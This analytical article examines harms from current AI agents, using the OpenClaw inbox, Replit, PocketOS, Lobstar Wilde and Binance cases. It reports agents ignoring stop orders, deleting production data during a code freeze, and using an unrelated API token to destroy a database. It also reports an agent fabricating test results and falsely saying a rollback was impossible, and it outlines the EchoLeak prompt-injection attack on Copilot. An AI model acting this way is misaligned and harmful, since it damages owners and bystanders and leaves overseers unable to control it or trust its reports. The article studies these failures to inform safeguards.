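# Harm from current AI agents and the case for deploying them now

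## What an AI agent is and what counts as harm

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through other software and acts on the results. On its own, a language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can only respond to text with text. Once a programmer connects it to a command line, a mailbox or a bank account, its output can change files, send messages and move money. Agents now write software, book appointments and reply to customers. Some have deleted data, lost money or entered systems without authorization. Developers, customers and governments disagree about whether agents should be in general use before they are reliable, and part of the disagreement comes from loose use of the words "agent" and "harm".

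### The agent loop

For a long time "agent" had no settled meaning. Researchers were already complaining about this in 1994, and Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, recalls gathering 211 definitions on Twitter. He settled on defining an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any operation the surrounding program can perform for the model, such as reading a file or sending an email. The loop can stop once the goal is reached.

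*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Control returns to the user only when the model produces a final message. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and the loop itself doesn't require a person to look at any of them.

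The model can act only through the tools on its list, so those tools and the accounts, files and keys behind them (the agent's permissions) limit what a mistake can do. Each tool result makes the prompt longer, and the model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. When a Codex conversation grows past a set length, the program replaces it with a shorter version meant to preserve the substance, a step called compaction. An instruction left out of the shorter version no longer guides the model.

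### One inbox, three arrangements

Clearing an overfull inbox is an ordinary job for an agent. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, advertises it in the first sentence of its website (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). Suppose an inbox holds 5,000 messages and the model misjudges one in every hundred, marking as rubbish 50 messages that the owner wants to keep.

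A narrow tool gives an answer and leaves the next step to a person. Here, it would print a list of suggested deletions, and the 50 mistakes on that list would do no damage unless the owner acted on them.

An agent that asks before each deletion also formally leaves the decision with her. But 5,000 confirmations at three seconds each take more than four hours, and few people would read the last thousand as carefully as the first ten. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies 695 reported failures of deployed AI systems and describes several ways an approval step can fail. The agent can skip it, the designers can leave it out for the one operation that matters, or the person can start approving requests without really checking them. Even when checking has lapsed, the owner still approves each deletion separately, so if she notices a mistake she can refuse the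 next one.

If an agent deletes messages without asking, the owner makes only one decision, at the start. All 50 mistakes can take effect within minutes, before she has read anything. The agent may also wrongly delete more than 50 messages, because agents working in bulk often apply a rule, such as "everything older than this date", and a wrong rule can delete thousands.

Whether she can get the messages back depends on which command the agent uses to remove them, a detail most users never see. Gmail's developer reference, Google's *Method*, describes a delete command that works immediately and permanently, and advises programmers to use the trash command instead. According to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*, users can recover mail from the trash for 30 days. So if an agent can only use the trash command, its owner has a month to undo a deletion she never approved. If it uses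 the delete command, she can't recover the messages, even if it asked her first.

An agent used as a narrow tool can easily start acting without approval, as Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta (her field is getting AI systems to do what people intend), found in February 2026. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her posts about it. She had used OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox for weeks without trouble. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent still had the power to remove mail. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which condenses the agent's earlier context, and by her account the instruction was lost in the process. The screenshots quoted by Landymore, in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, show the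 agent saying it would trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a keep list. Yue told it not to, then twice told it to stop. It carried on until she ran to the computer running it and shut it down.

Her explanation is plausible. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* gives the same one: a rule typed into the chat is likely to fade as the program compresses the conversation, while a rule in the agent's memory file survives. But this diagnosis was made after the fact, and Yue also said she might have missed a "be proactive" instruction when she removed all the ones she could find from the agent's configuration files. Readers also told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to the plain message "stop", but none of the messages Landymore quotes consisted of that word alone.

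Accounts of the damage also differ. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. The agent later told Yue that it had "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds. *Incident 1542* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, says the agent only attempted to delete them. An agent's description of its own actions is weaker evidence than a log would be. Still, the screenshots also mention trashing, and trashed mail would have been recoverable for 30 days, so "irreversibly" is probably too strong, though Yue certainly lost control of the agent for a few minutes.

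Wang and colleagues argue from cases like Yue's that what people can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on how it is set up as well as how good the model is. A prohibition in the prompt is one more piece of text for the model to weigh, but an agent that lacks permission for an action can't take it. If Yue's agent had had no command for removing mail, it could only have suggested what to remove, even after losing her instruction.

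### Realized harm and demonstrated capability

Reports of agent failures mix losses that happened with losses that could have happened. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of publicly disclosed events involving agents, distinguishes between them. It records realized harm only where a real party suffered a real consequence. It classifies a successful attack that researchers stage against a live product as demonstrated capability, unless the attack actually affects someone.

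Two events from the summer of 2025 show the difference between realized and potential harm. In July, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, which is realized harm. In June, researchers had disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to its user's work email. An attacker could email the user instructions written for the model, a technique known as prompt injection. The user did not have to click on anything. When the user later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the attacker's email along with other material and follow the instructions to send private data out of the organization.

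Aim Labs, the security group that found the flaw, named it EchoLeak, and Microsoft classed it as critical and patched it, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. But nobody has documented a victim. Microsoft said that no attacker had reached sensitive user data, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports. In the public vulnerability record published by GCVE (2025), an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA rates the technical impact as "total" and the known exploitation as "none". This evidence is limited because CISA made its assessment three days after the record appeared, and Microsoft had an interest in saying that no data was reached. Even so, the public evidence supports Kumar and colleagues' decision to class the flaw as demonstrated capability, although the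 paper they cite for it has "real-world" exploit in its title.

The two kinds of event support different conclusions. EchoLeak proved that a particular attack worked on a widely used product, which is reason enough to fix the product, but it doesn't show how much data people lost. The Replit deletion proved that a loss occurred. Estimating how likely another loss is would require knowing the exposure, which is the number of tasks, or hours of use, in which the harm could have happened. One emptied inbox in a hundred would justify a very different policy from one in ten million, even though the news reports would look the same. Kumar and colleagues state that public disclosures don't include the exposure, so their catalog cannot be used to calculate failure rates.

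Realized harm can also be small. In one case that Wang and colleagues collected, a journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. He did lose the money, but a catalog with one entry per event gives his loss the same weight as a wrecked company database.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) shows that laws and catalogs define AI incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event". The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose wording many others borrow, requires that the system's use or malfunction lead to actual harm. The EU's AI Act is narrower still, requiring reports of "serious incidents" such as a death, serious harm to property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law on the most advanced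 models, SB 53, mostly concerns deaths and catastrophes, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. The Copilot flaw could enter the AI Incident Database as a near harm, but it would not be an incident under the OECD's definition. A claim that incidents are rising is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used to count them.

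### What else the word "incident" hides

Some realized harms involve a deployed agent, meaning one that customers or staff are using for real work, and others involve an agent in training or under test. Tests can also affect outsiders. Kumar and colleagues list a research demonstration in which code under an attacker's control ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented. The distinction matters for policy because postponing a release prevents the harms of deployment but does not by itself prevent harm during testing. Yue's agent was deployed in this sense, since she was using it on her own mail, and its weeks of good behavior on the toy inbox were the test.

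The remedy depends on whether there is an attacker. EchoLeak needed someone to write a malicious email, but nobody attacked Yue or the company that lost its database on Replit. A filter that catches hidden instructions in incoming mail would have helped against EchoLeak but done nothing for Yue. One installation can have both problems, since an agent with access to an inbox reads whatever strangers send there. A system also doesn't have to be very independent to be open to attack. Copilot was answering a user's question when the EchoLeak flaw came into play.

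An agent can harm the person who chose to use it, as happened to Yue, who gave OpenClaw access and suffered the consequences herself. It can also harm a bystander, meaning a person or organization that did not choose to use it. The bystander may have little to do with the agent or its user, as in a small case from Australia, where a man named Andrew had an OpenClaw agent booking gym classes for him. According to Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild*, Andrew was fourth on a waitlist and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent reported that the gym's booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this by removing the person in first place. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642*, Andrew asked it to reverse the removal and it reported that it could not. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*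 adds that the stranger would have to rejoin at the back of the queue, and that nobody seems to have told them.

The security researcher Florian Roth objected that this was hardly an agent running loose, since Andrew had explicitly asked about being moved up. His point is fair in that Andrew is partly to blame, as is the gym's software supplier. But the stranger had agreed to none of it and had no agent to switch off, so the argument that adults may take risks with their own inboxes applies poorly here, though it applies fairly well to Yue's case.

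### The choice at issue

People who accept these distinctions can still disagree about what to do with an agent that is useful but sometimes fails. One option is to release it now and let users decide what access to give it. Work gets done sooner, and developers learn things from real inboxes that they didn't learn from simplified test inboxes, but users and bystanders are harmed by the agent's failures.

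Another is a restricted release, which makes the agent available only to some users, for some tasks or with added limits. The inbox agent, for example, might be able to move messages to the trash but not permanently delete them, or it might be able to remove only a set number before a person checks its work. If such limits work, they reduce the damage a mistake can do, but they also take away some of the convenience that made the agent attractive.

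The remaining option is to hold the agent back until it meets a stated standard of reliability. Someone would have to decide how many wrong deletions per thousand messages to allow, what size of inbox to test, whether to include messages from an attacker, and who does the measuring. Until the agent passes, people who want it go without it or use something else. Developers are not the only ones who can hold an agent back. Landymore reports that executives at Meta and other companies had banned employees from running OpenClaw on their work machines, while anyone at home could still install it.

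## Coding agents and assistants that deleted live data

Software companies usually keep at least two copies of a product. Customers use one, called production, and programmers try out changes on another, called development or staging. Mistakes in the development copy do little harm as long as nothing connects it to the live data. In the two best documented deletions by coding agents, on the platform Replit in July 2025 and at a small company called PocketOS in April 2026, the agent was doing development work but had access to production. The data was recovered in both cases, though some of the coverage described it as permanently lost, and people still disagree about who was at fault.

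### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language, known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run online software businesses, spent part of July 2025 trying it and posting about it. He still seemed positive at the end of day 8, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, even though an apology email the agent had written at his request contained falsehoods or half-truths. On day 9 he found that the agent had deleted a live database, which Fortune reported held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

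The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a study that rebuilds reported incidents offline, says Lemkin had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. But nothing on the platform seems to have enforced the freeze, so it was apparently just an instruction the user typed, which the model might or might not follow. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, responded to complaints about this by announcing work on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat.

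The agent also gave Lemkin wrong information. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page mentions fabricated test results and fake data. The most consequential error came when Lemkin asked about recovering the records, and the agent said that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. That was false, and he recovered the data himself. He could have found this out sooner, because Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out. Lemkin believed the agent, and some of the press accepted his account, including Analytics India Magazine, which reported that the operation could not be reversed.

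The harm was real but temporary. Lemkin later told Fortune that if he had known how often AI systems get things wrong, the same things would have happened, but he would have challenged the agent's account. Masad publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, although Lemkin's wording could be read as doubting this.

Lemkin's main complaint at the time was that the product disobeyed him. He asked how anyone could use it in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". On this view, the model was at fault, and the fix is a model that follows instructions more reliably.

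In a post reproduced in SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), Masad wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from production, and that this should never be possible. It was possible because development and the live application originally shared one database, as Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, on the company's blog. This made changes simpler, but any experiment ran on real records. The shared database is the explanation with the most support. Replit acted on it first, and Wang, Alam and colleagues found in their rebuild that the loss disappeared once the agent's tests ran on a temporary database. The model still had to run the destructive command, but with separate databases the same command would have destroyed test data.

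Lemkin also took risks by keeping live records in a project he was building with an unfamiliar tool, and by continuing after the tool had given him false information. But vibe coding appeals to people because they don't need to know how software is put together. Few of them would think to ask whether the test and live versions shared a database, as they did by default on Replit.

The backup worked, and Lemkin lost time because he thought it wouldn't, so weak backups explain little of what happened. A rollback does, however, discard everything done after the saved state, including good work.

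Masad offered Lemkin a refund and announced several changes within days. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, at first in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Masad also listed one-click restoration from backups, the planning mode, and a requirement that the agent consult Replit's documentation, which would address the false answer about rollback.

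The separation has since become standard. Replit's documentation now describes a production database for each published application and a development database that the agent edits. When the user publishes a new version, Replit applies changes in the development database's structure to the live one, including any deleted tables or columns. An agent's mistake in development could therefore still remove live data, but only after a person publishes the new version.

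### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicles. The fullest account of what happened there is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a long post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane. Crane had a stake in how the story was told, since he was angry with two suppliers and had already contacted lawyers when he wrote it.

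On the afternoon of Friday, April 24, Cursor, a popular coding agent, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. It was running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's leading model. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail was not the one the system expected. Instead of reporting the problem, it set out to fix it by deleting a volume (the virtual disk that holds a database) on the servers of Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

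To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, which works as a password for programs. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created this token so that a command-line program could add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation, including deletion. The agent sent Railway one request with the token and the volume's identifier. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

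The backups Crane could see also disappeared. He quotes Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. His newest other copy was three months old. He alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later nobody there could tell him whether recovery was possible.

By then it was Saturday, and the rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Reservations from the past three months were missing, as were new customer accounts. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS's payment system kept billing some of its newest clients, who were missing from the restored database. The bystanders, in the sense used earlier, included the rental firms, which had chosen PocketOS but had no say in whether its programmers used an agent, and the drivers, who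 had probably heard of neither PocketOS nor the agent.

Reports disagree about when this happened and how much PocketOS lost. The deletion happened on Friday, April 24. Crane wrote that it was a Friday, one day after a Railway announcement of April 23, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives April 24. The later dates are those of Crane's post, which appeared on Saturday, and of the news coverage that followed.

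Crane and Railway agree that the three months of reservations were recovered, although other accounts report lost data. The OECD's catalog entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, whose text an AI system generated, lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". Techzine reported that data from recent months could not be fully recovered. Both descriptions match Crane's first post, which he wrote before Railway found the data. Crane announced the recovery in a message that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates to April 27 and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, dates to Sunday the 26th, a difference that time zones could explain. For Railway, Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer is back "with all their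 data". Neither Crane nor Railway gives the age of the restored copy, so a few hours of entries may have needed retyping.

The 30-hour figure covers the time from the deletion to Crane's post. By the time he wrote it, his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps. So they were completely without the system for less than 30 hours, and without their recent data for about two days.

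Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in direct contact. Crane therefore spent most of the two days waiting for someone who knew that a usable copy existed. His post is inconsistent about when Cooper learned of the problem. Crane quotes an early reply from Cooper on X, but further down he complains that Cooper had not responded publicly.

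### Who was at fault at PocketOS

Several things had to go wrong for this deletion to happen, and the people involved have mostly stressed somebody else's part in it.

The model's part is hard to excuse, because nobody had asked for a deletion and the agent used a key that nobody had given it for that purpose. Cooper's statement to ABC News, which Leib quotes, blames a "rogue customer AI". Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, adds that a person who types a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. He also argues that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going. To the objection that he should have bought a better model, Crane replied that he was using what he considered the best one on the market and had given it written safety rules.

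A case from Railway's support forum weakens the contrast between people and agents. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes deleted the wrong one, using the same request that the PocketOS agent later used (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The post mentions no agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to volumes deleted through the website's dashboard. So a person could apparently make much the same mistake as the agent. But the customer's case included no search through unrelated files for a working key, which is the part of the PocketOS story most specific to an agent.

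The exchange also shows that Railway's staff knew about the gap. The company already gave customers who deleted a volume 48 hours to change their minds, but it had not extended that protection to deletions requested by programs. Abdelwahab says this was because scripts relied on the old behavior, in which the system carries out any authenticated request. Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to those requests too.

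Crane and Railway disagree about how broad the token had to be. Crane writes that every Railway token can do everything. Abdelwahab lists four kinds, from one that covers a whole account to ones limited to a single project or environment. He regrets that PocketOS's token was of the broadest kind and concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Crane's claim is too strong, but a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab distinguishes the account, workspace and project tokens by which systems they reach. He doesn't describe any of them as allowing small operations, such as changing a domain, while blocking the deletion of a volume. A token limited to the production project would still have needed access to production to manage its domains, and might have been able to delete its volume too.

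It is also unclear why a task in staging led the agent to a production volume. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, concluded that PocketOS had used one volume for both environments. If so, even a token restricted to staging could have destroyed the live data, and the fault would lie with PocketOS's setup, as it did with Replit's in 2025. The agent's later explanation hints that the environments shared a volume, but neither Crane nor Railway confirms this.

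Crane is right that a backup deleted along with the original offers no protection against accidental deletion. Abdelwahab replies that Railway keeps separate disaster copies elsewhere, and that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The successful recovery supports Railway's account, and the common claim that the agent destroyed all the backups is wrong. But the customer couldn't see the surviving copies, and support staff didn't offer them to him for two days, so they were little help to him that Saturday morning. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

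Many of the programmers on Hacker News blamed Crane. They wrote that he had left a powerful key where the agent could find it and had not kept a recent copy of his data with another provider, as businesses that depend on a database ordinarily do. Several noticed that he had written a great deal about Cursor and Railway and almost nothing about PocketOS. Crane later accepted part of this criticism. "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer," he wrote in a reply that PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes. He added that a driver who has paid for airbags isn't to blame when they turn out not to exist. The owner of another website, quoted in TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, was harder on himself after a similar accident. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" to run the commands that create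 and destroy his servers, and had thereby given up his last safety layer.

Crane's comparison with airbags applies best to Cursor. He says Cursor's documentation advertises guardrails that can stop commands which would damage production systems, and a plan mode that limits the agent to reading until the user approves. Commenters also cite a post in which Crane says the agent was in plan mode. If that is correct, Cursor's own restriction failed, and Crane had done more to protect himself than his critics allow. However, his long post doesn't mention plan mode, and one commenter thought the claim must be an exaggeration. A log from Cursor could show whether plan mode was on, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

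The loss had many contributing causes, and removing any of several would have prevented or shortened it. Responsibility therefore depends more usefully on who could easily have prevented the loss and had reason to know of the risk. By that standard, Railway bears the most responsibility. It had already built a safeguard, had recently seen a customer lose data for lack of it, and needed only days to install a fix. PocketOS comes next, because a daily copy stored elsewhere would have cut the loss from a weekend to an afternoon. The model's choice started the incident, but PocketOS couldn't have predicted that choice and couldn't correct the model afterwards.

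### Confirmation or delay

Crane's first demand was that destructive operations should require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Programmers on Hacker News pointed out that programs use an API, the interface through which they send each other requests, so that no person has to be present. One argued that the agent would have answered yes if the system had replied "are you sure?", and would have sent both requests if deletion had taken two. Another objected that requiring a human for every deletion would make it impossible to automate any cleanup.

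These objections apply to a confirmation that goes back to the agent, but less to one sent to a person's phone. As with the inbox, though, an owner who gets fifty such messages a day will stop reading them. Some hosting companies instead offer deletion protection, where the owner marks a database as protected and a program has to remove the mark in a separate step before it can delete anything. That stops accidents in scripts, but an agent trying to get around an obstacle could remove the mark too, unless its key lacks permission to do so.

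A delay works if someone notices the deletion in time, even if the agent doesn't stop and the owner has read nothing beforehand. Crane noticed within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have saved his data and spared his customers the disruption on Saturday. But the PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and a company that discovered such a loss on Monday morning would have missed the deadline by most of a day.

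Railway also recommends that agents connect through a dedicated service, which gives them a fixed set of tools and short-lived keys. Crane criticizes this service at length, but the PocketOS agent never used it. The agent found a key on the computer and sent a request straight to Railway. An agent with safe tools can still do this if it can run commands and an old key has been left in a file, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the service makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

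### Reading an agent's "confession"

Both deletions became famous partly because of what the agents wrote afterwards. The Replit agent described a "catastrophic failure" and wrote that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. The PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as the agent's written testimony.

Such a text is weaker evidence than it looks. When someone asks an agent why it did something, the question is added to the prompt, and the model generates a plausible reply without looking up a stored motive. The question can supply much of the answer. Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?", and the agent agreed and continued in the same terms. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further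 in Confession* attributes the tone of the PocketOS text to the obsequiousness of chatbots, which is at least as good an explanation as remorse.

Some Hacker News commenters saw value in these explanations. Some pointed out that many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and that this text can still be in the conversation when the user asks for an explanation. Others had found that a model's explanation sometimes identifies the part of a prompt that led it astray. Both observations are reasons to use such an explanation as a lead. For example, an investigator could check a log for the empty queries the Replit agent mentioned, but not for whether it "panicked". Where the earlier reasoning survives, an investigator can read it directly.

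Some claims in the two texts can be checked, and they are wrong or doubtful. The Replit agent was wrong about rollback. It also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin's experiment was only in its ninth day. The PocketOS agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a disk at a hosting company is not a git command, so the agent had not broken that rule read literally, though any programmer would see that the rule's purpose covered the deletion. The agent's claim to have violated every principle is easy to generate after the event, and it hides the more useful finding that the written rule was too narrow.

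The quoted rules do help show whether the agent still had its instructions. The PocketOS rules were standing instructions, so they were probably in the model's context when it deleted the volume. By Summer Yue's account, her OpenClaw agent lost her instruction to only suggest deletions, then removed more than 200 emails. A more permanent rule might have saved her emails, but it would not have helped Crane, whose rules were already permanent.

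### A deletion with a disputed culprit

In October 2026 the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, an athletic competition show, lost its finished season weeks before broadcast. TV4, the broadcaster that had commissioned the show, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor" and not to AI. Sources had told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent with access to the production server had deleted the season, and media around the world reported the story as another agent accident, for instance in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

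The article under that headline includes TV4's finding, so anyone who finished it would have known that the cause was in dispute. Wang, Alam and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources they could find, and classed this record and one other as contradicted. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after correcting a detail such as a date, a number or the name of a model. By that measure, false alarms are rare and small errors are common. This fits the PocketOS coverage, which was right that data had been deleted but wrong that it was permanently lost.

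TV4's conclusion is also open to doubt. A broadcaster may prefer one embarrassing explanation to another, and "the human factor" could mean either that a person deleted the files by hand or that someone gave a program access it should not have had. Settling the question would require a server record showing which account issued the command and what was controlling that account. Without such a record, the case can't count as a deletion by an agent.

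The headline is also a poor guide to preventing such a loss. If a person deleted the season, keeping agents off the server would not have saved it. The program director blamed a failed backup system, and a working backup would have helped whether a person or an agent deleted the season. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to re-edit the whole season.

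## Agents with access to money: a mistaken transfer and the Binance theft

A company can often restore a lost database from a copy, but to undo a payment, the sender has to get the money back from whoever received it. Banks can reverse some payments, but cryptocurrency, digital money transferred through a shared public ledger, doesn't go through a bank, so a mistaken transfer is usually irreversible unless the recipient agrees to return it. In February 2026 an agent gave away a large holding of cryptocurrency by mistake, with no attacker involved. In October thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools.

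### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Lobstar Wilde was an agent with an X account and its own wallet, the software and keys that control a cryptocurrency holding. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, created it as an experiment, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026). Its goal was to turn $50,000 worth of SOL, the Solana network's currency, into $1 million, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026). It also held a large amount of LOBSTAR, a memecoin (a token that people trade mostly as a joke or a gamble).

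On February 22, a user called "treasure David" asked the agent for 4 SOL toward his uncle's medical treatment. The agent sent him about 52.4 million LOBSTAR, roughly 5% of all the tokens in existence. HodlFM quotes the agent as saying it had tried to send a beggar "four dollars" and had sent its "entire holdings" instead. David's story about his uncle may have been false, but he asked only for a small sum, and nobody tricked the agent into sending a large one.

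A popular explanation is that the agent made a mistake about units. ForkLog attributes it to an X user called Branch, who suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but sent 52.439 million after misreading a "raw" API response. Software that moves tokens usually counts them in their smallest unit, much as a payment system might store $12.50 as 1,250 cents. If one token is a million units, a raw figure of 52,439,000,000 means 52,439 tokens. A program that divided by 1,000 instead of 1,000,000 would get 52,439,000 tokens, a thousand times too many. Not dividing at all would have given 52 billion tokens, about fifty times as many as existed, and the transfer would have failed.

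Prices offer a rough check on this. *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) values the transfer at roughly $250,000 at the time, so a thousandth of it was worth about $250. That is a believable price for 4 SOL but far more than "four dollars". Four dollars would have bought about 840 tokens, making the error a factor of about 62,500, which a misplaced decimal point could not produce. The agent probably wrote "dollars" instead of SOL, so its account of this mistake is no more reliable than the Replit agent's account of its own.

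The Bitcoin Street Journal instead attributes the transfer to a crash that ended the agent's session and erased its knowledge of how many tokens it already had, though it could still use the wallet. It says the agent then mistook its whole holding for something it had just bought. That belief would explain why the agent sent everything, as it says it did, whereas a slipped decimal point would have matched the full balance only by coincidence. Branch's figure of 52,439 also has the same digits as the amount sent, so Branch may simply have divided that amount by a thousand. On this evidence the crash seems the better explanation, although ForkLog reports that the agent was handing out rewards worth $500 within hours, so it must have kept or acquired some tokens. A log of what the agent read just before the transfer would show which explanation is right. If the crash was the cause, the agent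 erred because it had lost information about its balance, much as Summer Yue's agent did after losing an instruction.

In either case, wallet software that refused any single transfer above 1% of the balance would have blocked the mistaken transfer and allowed a gift of Branch's size, regardless of the model's reasoning. Such a limit might still be necessary with a newer model, since Wang, Alam and colleagues found that current models still repeat reported mistakes in a substantial share of runs.

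### What the tokens were worth

The tokens were probably worth about $250,000 at the time of the transfer, though most headlines put the loss at about $441,000. Sikder gives the lower figure for that moment, the agent also wrote of a quarter of a million, and ForkLog explains that the price rose afterwards. HodlFM gives $441,788 as the value at the time of the transfer, but ForkLog's order of events fits the other numbers better. If 5% of the tokens were worth $441,788, all of them were worth between $8 million and $9 million, and HodlFM reports a total of that size only after the price had crashed and recovered.

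The recipient got about $40,000, far less than either sum. A market price is the price of the latest trade, which may have involved only a few hundred dollars. Someone who sells 5% of all the tokens at once soon runs out of buyers at that price and has to accept less. HodlFM reports that the sale pushed the market value of all LOBSTAR down to around $600,000, which made 5% of the tokens worth about $30,000. According to Whale Alert, he sold only part of what he received, so he may have ended up with more than $40,000 in all.

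Pash could not have sold the tokens for $441,000 either, at least not quickly. His loss was between the $40,000 that a hurried sale brought in and the $250,000 the holding was worth at market prices that Sunday. The higher figure in the headlines includes a later rise in price, which publicity about the mistake may have helped to cause. Any other LOBSTAR owners who sold during the crash lost money because of a gift they had nothing to do with.

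### The Binance theft

Most recorded agent harm, like Pash's loss, involved no attacker. Wang, Alam and colleagues studied 72 incidents with real-world harm, and 62 had none. The largest loss connected with an AI tool was a theft from Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume, which holds customers' coins and lets them trade. On October 29, 2026, thieves began emptying its hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw quickly. Two days later the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. North Korea denied it, according to Greig's *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (2026).

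Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, mentioned an engineer's compromised laptop but no AI tool. The company had found no evidence that anyone had stolen its private keys, the secret codes that authorize transfers from a wallet. A fuller report on November 3 mentioned the AI tool and described preparations going back to June. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the most detailed summary of that report.

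In June an engineer on the wallet team clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of a common developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September they approached a second engineer through a job site, interviewed him for a position at a fake company, and had him download a test assignment containing malicious code. Binance's security software did not detect it. On October 20 the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two colleagues who worked on the wallets, including the engineer from June. That engineer's machine held a credential for installing new software on Binance's systems, which the attackers used nine days later to start the withdrawals.

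The transfers continued for nearly four hours. Binance had to work out how to revoke the attackers' authorizations during the theft, which slowed its response, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). The company and its partners froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. If Binance recovers all of that, it will have lost about $3.5 billion.

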